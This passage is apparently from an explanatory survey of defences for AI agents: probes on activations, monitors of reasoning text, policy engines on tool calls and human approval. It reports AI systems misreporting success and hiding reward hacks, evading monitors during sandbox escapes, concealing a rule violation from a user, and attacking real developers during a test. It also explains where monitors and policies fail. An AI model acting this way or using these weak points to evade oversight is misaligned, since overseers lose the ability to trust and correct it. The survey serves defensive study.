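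Probes can regain part of the performance they lose on unfamiliar data. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input, read the probe there, and removed the instruction before the model answered. This raised AUC on unseen data sets by up to about 4 points. Asking for a choice between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign".

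### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose an agent service handles 1,000,000 tool calls, of which 100 are harmful. A probe detects 95% of the harmful calls and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It flags 95 harmful calls and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 1 alarm in 106 is real.

In general, if a fraction π of calls is harmful, the probe catches a fraction r of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, the share of real alarms is

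πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When π is very small, f matters far more than r. Raising r from 95% to 100% would add 5 real alarms but leave all 9,999 false ones. For half of all alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one false alarm per 10,500 harmless calls.

Adding a second, more careful check is usually easier. Suppose it examines only the calls the probe flagged and keeps 90% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones.

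| | Harmful calls | Harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 100 | 999,900 |
| After the probe | 95 | 9,999 |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 200 |

About 30% of the remaining alarms are real, and the resource-intensive check had to examine only 1% of the traffic. However, the system now misses 14 or 15 harmful calls instead of 5. The 90% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate apply to calls the probe has already flagged, so an operator has to measure them on those calls, not on ordinary traffic.

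Production systems use this arrangement, called a cascade. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. The system accepts a request that scores τ₁ or less, flags one that scores τ₂ or more, and sends anything in between to a language model to decide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. When choosing the thresholds, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

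*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defense against people who try to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. The system never refuses a request because of the first score alone, so the first stage can use a loose threshold. In an earlier version with a small language model as the first stage, about 10% of traffic went on to the second.

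In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges and used less than a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found one method that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the system would raise 500 alarms per million exchanges. If 100 of the million exchanges were harmful, as in the example above, at least 400 of the 500 alarms would be false.

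*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a probe that outperformed language-model classifiers on long agent sessions. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the session, so each token's score also reflects earlier messages. The researchers divided sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text.

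Some of that advantage may come from the labels. The probe trained on more than a million labels that a language model produced in a multi-step procedure, while Kimi K3 had to judge each chunk in one call from a written policy. The language models did better than the probe on isolated requests at low false-alarm rates. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, so even a probe this accurate benefits from a second stage.

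### What a probe costs to run

A probe's arithmetic takes very little compute. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probe uses less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model classifier. Getting the activations to the probe without delaying the model is harder. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, a software library for running probes on live traffic, estimates the delay for each new token as the number of activation vectors the probe needs, multiplied by the time to copy and score one of them.

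Alfano and colleagues measured how much a probe slowed a model that ran on four GPUs for 64 simultaneous users and released text only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of those GPUs, the system produced 4.8% less text per second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth GPU for the probe, the system produced only 0.6% less text per second, but output per GPU was about 20% lower because of the extra GPU.

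### When a probe may block

A probe can block an action only if its score arrives in time. In Khatri's library, an inline probe runs as part of text generation and can stop the request, while an asynchronous probe runs alongside it and only reports. The operator must decide in advance whether the model continues (failing open) or stops (failing closed) if an inline probe returns no score within a time limit. On vLLM, a common program for serving models, at least one more token usually appears after the decision to stop. For an agent, this delay is harmless as long as the harness waits for the probe's result before executing a finished tool call.

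The probe also needs a threshold that catches harmful tasks at an acceptable false-alarm rate, which a high AUROC doesn't guarantee. For example, if six of 100 harmless tasks score above every harmful task and the other 94 score below them all, the AUROC is 0.94. But any threshold that keeps false alarms to 5% must be higher than every harmful task's score, so the probe catches none of them.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a probe on a Qwen2.5-7B agent predicted with an AUROC of 0.922 whether the agent would carry out a planted instruction. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent did so. With two other monitors, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of tasks produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao had set a minimum of 40 harmful tasks for a reliable test, so the failure to catch any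 of the 38 is a warning sign but not a reliable estimate of the probe's detection rate.

False alarms also accumulate over a task. If each of n checks independently raises a false alarm with probability p, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5% per check, at least one false alarm occurs in 40% of harmless tasks with ten checks and 64% with twenty. An operator who wants to interrupt few harmless tasks must therefore choose the alarm threshold based on the false-alarm rate per task.

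Setting a strict threshold takes a lot of data. By Gao's formula, an operator who wants to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below α needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α) independent harmless examples. That is 59 examples for α = 5% and almost 30,000 for α = 0.01%, which is close to the rate at which half the alarms in the earlier example would be real.

For most agents, these requirements rule out blocking a run just because the model was exposed to an attack. Reading a web page with a planted instruction is a normal event, and Sinha's first probe would have stopped all 99 runs in which the model ignored the attack. Blocking is easier to defend when the label describes the harmful act itself, the operator has measured false alarms on its own traffic, and a mistaken stop does much less damage than the harmful act would. Otherwise, the alarm should trigger another check.

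An alarm can also trigger a mild intervention. When their exposure probe raised an alarm, Dong and colleagues inserted a short passage about prompt injection at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult AgentDojo attacks, this cut the success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% against Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero against Qwen3.5-27B. Inserting the passage at every turn worked about as well against attacks, but Qwen3-8B then completed only 54.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69.1% when the passage was inserted only after an alarm. A false alarm does little harm because the agent keeps working. However, the model can still follow the injected instructions, and 7% of attacks on GPT-oss-20B succeeded despite the intervention.

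None of these probes can be relied on to stop an attacker who adapts to it. Dong and colleagues rewrote attacks to fool the agent, and Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks written without feedback from the probe, so neither set of attacks was adapted to the probe. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model disguise harmful requests as stories, their selected probe missed 42% of the disguised requests.

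### The three cases

In case A, a probe can't detect the theft of the SSH key unless the model has opened the test script. A probe for malicious code might then detect it, but the probes for cyber misuse are a poor fit because their training examples mainly showed users asking for harmful help.

Case B, the README with a planted upload step, is the best case for a probe. An exposure probe's score could rise as soon as the file enters the context, before the model requests the upload. But a legitimate README is also full of instructions. A fair test would compare each planted step with a harmless setup step of the same length and style in the same file, so that the probe couldn't pass by detecting only length or the presence of an instruction. If the probe passed, an alarm could send the next tool call to a second check. A commitment probe might add a warning that the model is about to comply,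 though in Sinha's experiments a classifier that read the same text did equally well.

An operator who rents a model can't read its activations, but could run a small open model on the same text and read that model's activations instead. Dong and colleagues' probe on Qwen3-8B detected exposure in other models' sessions about as well as probes on those models did.

In case C, the agent uses a colleague's access token to get around a missing permission. An exposure probe has nothing to detect because no instruction was planted. A suitable probe would need training examples of agents using tokens with and without permission in otherwise similar situations. It could work only if the model had read something that showed whose token it was, such as a folder with the colleague's name.

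General probes for mistaken tool calls are a weak substitute. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary runs of three models, and the probes reached an AUROC of only 0.62–0.70 on other ordinary runs. The model's uncertainty about the words of its tool call was a better predictor, at 0.72–0.80. Neither method is likely to help much in case C, where the agent may be certain about a call that works as it intended.

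## Controls on reasoning text

After activations, the next place for a control is the model's reasoning text. Software can pass this text to a second model that looks for signs of trouble. Unlike a probe, this monitor needs no access to activations. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitors that read the reasoning text did substantially better than those that read only actions and final outputs in almost every setting it covered. But the method works only while models keep writing down the reasoning that matters, and tests from late 2026 suggest newer models can leave more of it out.

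### What a monitor receives and when it runs

A reasoning monitor is usually a language model prompted with a question, such as whether the agent is sabotaging its task. It returns a yes or no, or a score that the operator compares with a threshold. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that AI companies, outside organizations and governments already use AI monitors during training, testing and deployment.

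Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's results, compared monitors that received different material:

- A CoT-only monitor reads the reasoning text, without tool calls, tool results or the final answer.
- An action-only monitor reads the tool calls, their results and the final answer, without the reasoning.
- An all-messages monitor reads everything.

The all-messages monitor generally did best, and OpenAI usually uses this kind in practice. But it also reads the most text that could mislead it. Guan and colleagues found a few cases in which an agent's final response fooled their monitors, apparently because the agent had written it to fool the model that graded its work.

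Like a probe, a reasoning monitor can block an action only if the harness waits for its result, which slows every step. Companies also run monitors on old records, as OpenAI did after its July 2026 incident. Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet during security tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

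To compare monitors, Guan and colleagues multiply two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of other runs that it leaves alone:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

A monitor that catches 80% of misbehavior and leaves 95% of other runs alone scores 0.76, the product of the two rates. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. The score doesn't depend on how common misbehavior is, so it can be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates, but it doesn't show what share of alarms are real. When harm is rare, a monitor with a high score can still raise mostly false alarms, just as a probe can.

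### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two properties of reasoning text: legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. The paper uses a language model to rate both, and several frontier models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. The ratings are intended for ordinary reasoning, and the paper recommends separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

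Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. No reasoning text is completely faithful, because the model's activations contain far more than the model writes. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) studies this gap.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of the model's behavior, such as whether it will cheat, from what the monitor can observe. It depends on the monitor as well as the model. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model reasons faithfully in French, but the monitor can't read French and so can't monitor it. Unfaithful reasoning text, which misrepresents why the model made a decision, can still be useful. If a model decides to alter a test and then invents a respectable reason for doing so, a monitor can still learn from the text that the model is about to alter the test.

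A control on reasoning text therefore depends on monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitorability can fail: the relevant information may be missing from the text, it may be in a form that others can't understand, or it may be clear but the monitor still gets the answer wrong. A better monitor can fix the third problem and perhaps the second, but not the first.

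### Why hard tasks should leave evidence

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organizations called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The argument for relying on it starts with the fixed number of layers in a standard language model, which limits how many consecutive steps the model can perform before it writes the next token. A longer calculation has to continue through the tokens the model writes, because only these carry a result from the last layer back to the first. If planning a harmful act takes more steps than this limit allows, at least part of the plan should appear in the text.

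This explains why the text should contain useful information, but not why people should be able to understand it. OpenAI's explanation is that a reasoning model starts out with ordinary human language and has no incentive to disguise its reasoning, because training rewards good final answers and doesn't penalize what the model writes along the way.

Guan and colleagues tested the result with three types of evaluation, 13 evaluations in all, across 24 environments. One type, process evaluations, uses problems with only a few known solutions. When a model gets the right answer, the monitor has to find one of those solutions in the model's reasoning. Another type, outcome-property evaluations, uses behavior that researchers can check independently. For example, if a model passes the tests for an impossible coding task, it must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of this.

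Intervention evaluations change the model's input and test whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time after a hint that a professor favors D. The hint's total effect is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60, so it must account for at least 0.60/0.85, or about 71%, of the D answers given with the hint. The monitor receives the full sensitivity score if it detects the hint's influence in at least that share of those answers.

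This can overstate a monitor's performance. In Guan and colleagues' example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses the rest of the time. A monitor could miss a quarter of the answers the hint influenced and still get a perfect score. The problem disappears if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, so Guan and colleagues recommend tasks where that answer is otherwise rare.

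Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and access to the reasoning helped monitors more than access to the actions. Training didn't seem to reduce monitorability much. Over two of OpenAI's large training runs, it rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of one run. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a monitorability tax. All the monitors in the study were OpenAI models, which may have had an advantage in reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

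### What models can leave out

The argument from difficulty doesn't apply to easy harmful acts. In OpenAI's Flaky-tools evaluation, models couldn't complete their task because information was missing or their tools failed. Some claimed success anyway, and there was no sign of the lie in their reasoning. Falsely claiming success takes no planning, so the models didn't need to write anything about it. Monitorability was also very low in an evaluation of whether models flatter users by siding with them in personal disputes.

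As models improve, they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the institute's results. This weakens the assumption that anything complicated has to appear in the text, though a test on math problems doesn't show how much of an attack a model could plan silently. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) recommends testing which dangerous tasks a model can do without its reasoning text before anyone relies on a monitor to catch them.

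A model might also leave incriminating parts out of its written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported testing 13 models for this ability, called controllability. Each of more than 13,000 tasks combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word or writing only in lowercase. The frontier models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed instructions such as solving a genetics problem without mentioning "chromosome" only 5% of the time. Control was better in larger models and worse when models reasoned for longer. Telling a model that a monitor was reading its reasoning raised compliance slightly.

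Later results are less reassuring. A LessWrong commenter points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) that Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control over its reasoning than other models, which nobody knew at its release because the test didn't exist yet. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, although they still struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These models were following explicit instructions, so the tests don't show how often a model would hide something without being told to. Greater control also doesn't always mean worse monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the type of evaluation.

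### The accidental penalty in Gemini training

Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high grade without doing the task as intended, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

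The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Cheng quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that are associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

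Anyone who read only the text would have concluded that the model was cheating less, when it was probably cheating more. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the associated features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the penalized run. Still, this is one small run with one comparison, and even at the end of the penalized run the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

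Guan and colleagues at OpenAI produced a similar effect on purpose by rewarding a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its reasoning became much shorter, and some of it shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel". In a second run, they penalized the model for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Monitorability fell slightly in only one of the 13 evaluations, perhaps because the topics rarely came up in training.

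Guan and colleagues warn that even when a model's reasoning isn't graded, training on final answers can affect it, and limits on length encourage the model to compress it. There may also be good reasons to train the reasoning directly. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that grading individual reasoning steps could improve safety even if it makes the text less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that rewarding reasoning that helps a monitor improved monitorability, including in models where it had already declined. It is still unknown whether the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion.

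### Who gets to read the text

Summaries like the ones OpenAI sends to Codex limit what outside monitors can do. When Guan and colleagues compared models from different developers, they had to leave out the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and the Claude 4 series because their developers provided only summaries. A summary may omit the sentence a monitor needs, and a company that rents the model can't check the summary against the original reasoning. The company therefore has to rely on the provider's monitoring or watch the agent's actions.

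Watching actions alone is becoming less reliable. AISI asked models to try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. The rate was 32% for the newest model AISI tested, whose developer it didn't name. Mythos 5.2 was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the percentages exclude the many runs in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

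An agent's full reasoning can reveal what its output leaves out. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that broke an explicit rule after receiving an unexpected tool result. In its reasoning, the agent acknowledged the rule and an acceptable alternative, and discussed concealing the violation. Its message to the user didn't mention the violation, so a customer who saw only that message would have had no reason to suspect anything.

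### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

Even an accurate statement about harm may be a poor guide to what the model will do. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI says no harm resulted.

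iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model's reasoning described the code-hosting site GitHub as probably real, yet treated the developers there as part of the test. One explanation is that the model didn't understand that it was attacking real people. AISI tested this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) by replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This didn't lower the attack rate, although when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

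Probes showed the same gap between recognizing a danger and avoiding it. An operator therefore can't treat a model's disapproval of an act as evidence that the model won't do it. A reasoning monitor should look for the plan itself, such as a decision to contact an outsider, and raise an alarm when a stated concern is followed by such a plan. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their improvement may not carry over fully to real use.

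Asking a model about its own conduct can still help if the monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its answer. OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions after they had finished, such as whether they had done something "sketchy". Monitors improved more when they read the reasoning these questions prompted than when they read only the reply. These results are preliminary, and questions asked after an action can't prevent it.

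### The three cases

In case A, where the test script steals an SSH key, the reasoning text can contain a warning only if the agent reads the script before running it. Even then, an all-messages monitor is more likely to catch the theft than a CoT-only monitor, because it receives the script's code as well as the agent's comments on it.

In case B, the agent may write that the README's next step is to upload a private file and that it will do this. This reasoning is legible and may be faithful, but a monitor that checks for harmful intent would probably pass it, because the agent is only trying to finish the setup. A better monitor would check whether the agent is about to send private data somewhere the user didn't mention, which requires seeing the user's request as well as the reasoning. If the monitor also reads the README, the planted instructions could mislead it too.

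Case C suits a reasoning monitor best. The agent has to notice the missing permission, look for another way in and choose a colleague's token, and it will often write about these steps. The harness could hold the download while a monitor checks whether anybody authorized the agent to use that token. But if the agent comes across the token while doing something else, using it takes hardly any planning, and the agent may not write down whose it is. Training that penalizes a model for discussing such shortcuts could make these omissions more common without making the agent less likely to use the token.

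## Controls on tool calls

A tool call is the first point at which an agent's action is explicit. Activations and reasoning text come earlier but are only evidence of what the model may do. Because a tool call has no effect until the harness carries it out, ordinary software can read it, check it against a rule, and easily stop the action. A harmful action may leave little evidence afterwards. Anthropic notes that once a planted instruction has led an agent to leak data, the log contains only a successful, authorized request.

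### One call through a policy engine

Suppose Dana asks an agent to send the March budget to her manager, Lee, and the model writes this call:

```
{
  "tool": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "lee@example.com",
    "attachment": "budget-march.xlsx"
  }
}
```

The harness holds the call and passes it to a policy engine, a program that checks proposed actions against a set of rules. The rules need facts that the call doesn't contain, so the harness adds the name of the user and the origin of each argument. The engine can then check four things:

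1. Tool: may this agent send email at all?
2. User: may Dana share this file?
3. Arguments: may the person at this address read the budget?
4. Data origin: did the address come from Dana or the company directory, or from text that an outsider could have written?

If the directory supplied the address and Lee may read the file, the engine allows the call. If Dana typed an address outside the company, the engine might ask her to confirm it. If the same outside address came from an email the agent had just read, the engine should deny the call. The two calls to the outside address can be identical, so the engine can tell them apart only by the record of where the address came from.

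### Proposing an action and granting the authority for it

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* gives the rule "Above proposes; below decides", where "above" covers the model, the harness and the tools, and "below" covers the environment they run in. It recommends keeping the authoritative policy out of the harness, because many harnesses let users replace their parts, and software designed to be modified can't reliably protect its own checks. It also recommends using warning signals, such as anomaly scores, to reduce an agent's authority but never to extend it. For example, an alarm from a probe could change "allow" to "ask", but a reassuring score couldn't change "deny" to "allow".

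Credentials can enforce the same separation. An agent that holds its user's permanent password has all of the user's authority, whatever its task. NVIDIA recommends credentials that are narrow, short-lived and easy to revoke. For example, an operator could give an agent a token that can only read one code project and expires after an hour. If the model then proposes deleting the project, the code host will refuse even if the policy engine mistakenly allows it, and anyone who steals the token can use it only until it expires. Keeping the credential where the agent can't read it is safer still. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine where the agent's code runs gets a token for that session with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own access.

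### Fixed rules

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a policy engine on OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines with access to chat, email and files. They ran 169 prompt injection attacks against the agent on a real virtual machine with working email and chat accounts, code repositories and a cryptocurrency wallet, all of which they controlled. Without the policy engine, between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on which of five models ran the agent.

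All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded against every model. This was partly because the harness labelled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user before any model read them, although it labelled tool results correctly.

The defence has two layers. A filter searches each prompt for typical attack phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, before the model reads it. A policy engine then applies fixed rules to each tool call before the tool runs. The rules cover the type of tool, its arguments, the estimated cost, any alarm from the filter, and whether the agent has already touched sensitive data in this session. Each rule that applies returns allow, review or block, and the engine uses the strictest result. After too many blocked calls, the engine blocks all later calls.

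With the model GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 27.2% (46 attacks) to zero. On a separate set of harmless tasks, it interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls, sending eight to a person for review and blocking one. Both results depend on the rules, seven of which Zhao and colleagues wrote for the resources at risk in their own test, such as wallet files and firewall settings. They don't present the defence as general protection. They also count an attack as stopped when the engine sends the call to a person, so an operator would get the same result only if that person rejected the call.

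### CaMeL

Rules about data origin need a reliable record of it, and a language model doesn't keep one once trusted and untrusted text are in the same context. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, avoids the problem by dividing the work between two models. The idea comes from the programmer Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

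1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted material. It writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables, and the planning model never reads the contents.
3. When the program has to extract something from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model, which has no access to tools and can only return a value.
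4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as an ordinary Python function receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns allow or deny.

Adapted from an example by Nikolaou and colleagues, a plan to tell Bob about a meeting might be:

```
posts = read_channel("general")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", posts)
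send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a fourth line to the program, because the planning model wrote it before any model read the posts. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would block that message, but it would also block a message to the correct address, which comes from the same channel.

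Separating planning from reading works within one agent but can fail between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and one coordinated the other two. The protection held inside the database agent and the coordinator, whose plans didn't change when the database contained a planted instruction. But the tag marking the database text as untrusted was lost between agents, so the notification agent, which received the text as part of its instructions from the coordinator, treated it as trusted and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

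Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. These figures measure only the effect of separating planning from reading, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any of the policies in step 5. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest with the strongest models.

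*ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add to the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks each call only as it comes up, so it has no natural way to express a rule about the whole task, such as "every security ticket must be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes". It may also run most of a long plan before it reaches a call that the policy forbids. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the plan into a model of all its possible runs and checks them against such rules before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the planning model receives the offending sequence of steps and tries again. The translation simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

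### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025) lets the model choose one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, and tracks what data has entered the model's context. Each piece of data has a label (i, R), where i is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and R is the set of people who may read the data. A result derived from two pieces of data is untrusted if either of them is, and only people who may read both (R₁ ∩ R₂) may read the result. If Dana, Lee and Kim may read one file, and Lee, Kim and Omar may read another, only Lee and Kim may read a summary of the two.

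The policy engine applies two basic rules to these labels. An action with serious consequences requires a trusted call with trusted arguments, and a message may be sent only if every recipient is in the data's set of readers. Operators can loosen these rules, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting untrusted message text.

Applied to an ordinary agent, the requirement for trusted calls is crippling. As soon as the agent reads one email from outside, its whole context becomes untrusted, and so does every later call. FIDES keeps the context clean in five steps:

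1. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
2. The model can use the name in a later call, for example to forward an email that it hasn't read.
3. If the task requires processing the text, the model passes the variable to a quarantined model without tools. The answer goes into a new variable and inherits the labels of the data behind it.
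4. If the model has to read a variable to decide what to do next, it can ask to inspect it. The context then takes on the variable's label.
5. Before each call, FIDES replaces the names with the stored data and checks all the labels against the policy.

Suppose a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any of three new emails requests a meeting. The main model needs only one bit of information from the emails to choose its next step, so it queries the quarantined model for a yes or no and inspects only that answer. A policy can allow this because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool.

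Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The injection counts below exclude cases that the benchmark scored wrongly. The other columns give the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with policy | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
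| FIDES, no policy | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with policy | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The policy checks alone stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent. Hiding data in variables let the agent do some of the work that the checks would otherwise have blocked. With the policy in force, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent on average, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. Some tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names. GPT-4o and o1 are both old, so current models would probably fail less often. Other tasks failed by design, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

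The result of zero successful attacks also depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field marked as trusted. An operator can't label fields this way, because future attacks aren't known in advance. Even with perfect labels, the guarantee covers only direct copying of data. Someone who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secret data that led to the choice. A planted instruction can also corrupt an answer, for instance by making the quarantined model return an empty summary.

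### Approval by people

Many harnesses ask the user when no rule determines whether to allow a tool call. Claude Code originally asked before every file change, command and network request. Anthropic's usage records showed that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows.

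A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts are for routine commands that a careful user would also approve. An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the experiment may understate how careful people are with their own files.

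Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. Almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that always allows certain shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost any program. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command that begins with "python".

People are more critical when asked to approve something larger than a single action. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than danger, but they show that users do read plans. Human review has to be rare to add much protection. LivePI's result also depends on how carefully people review requests. If reviewers behaved like Anthropic's testers, most of the attacks that LivePI's policy engine sent for review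 would go ahead.

### Approval by models

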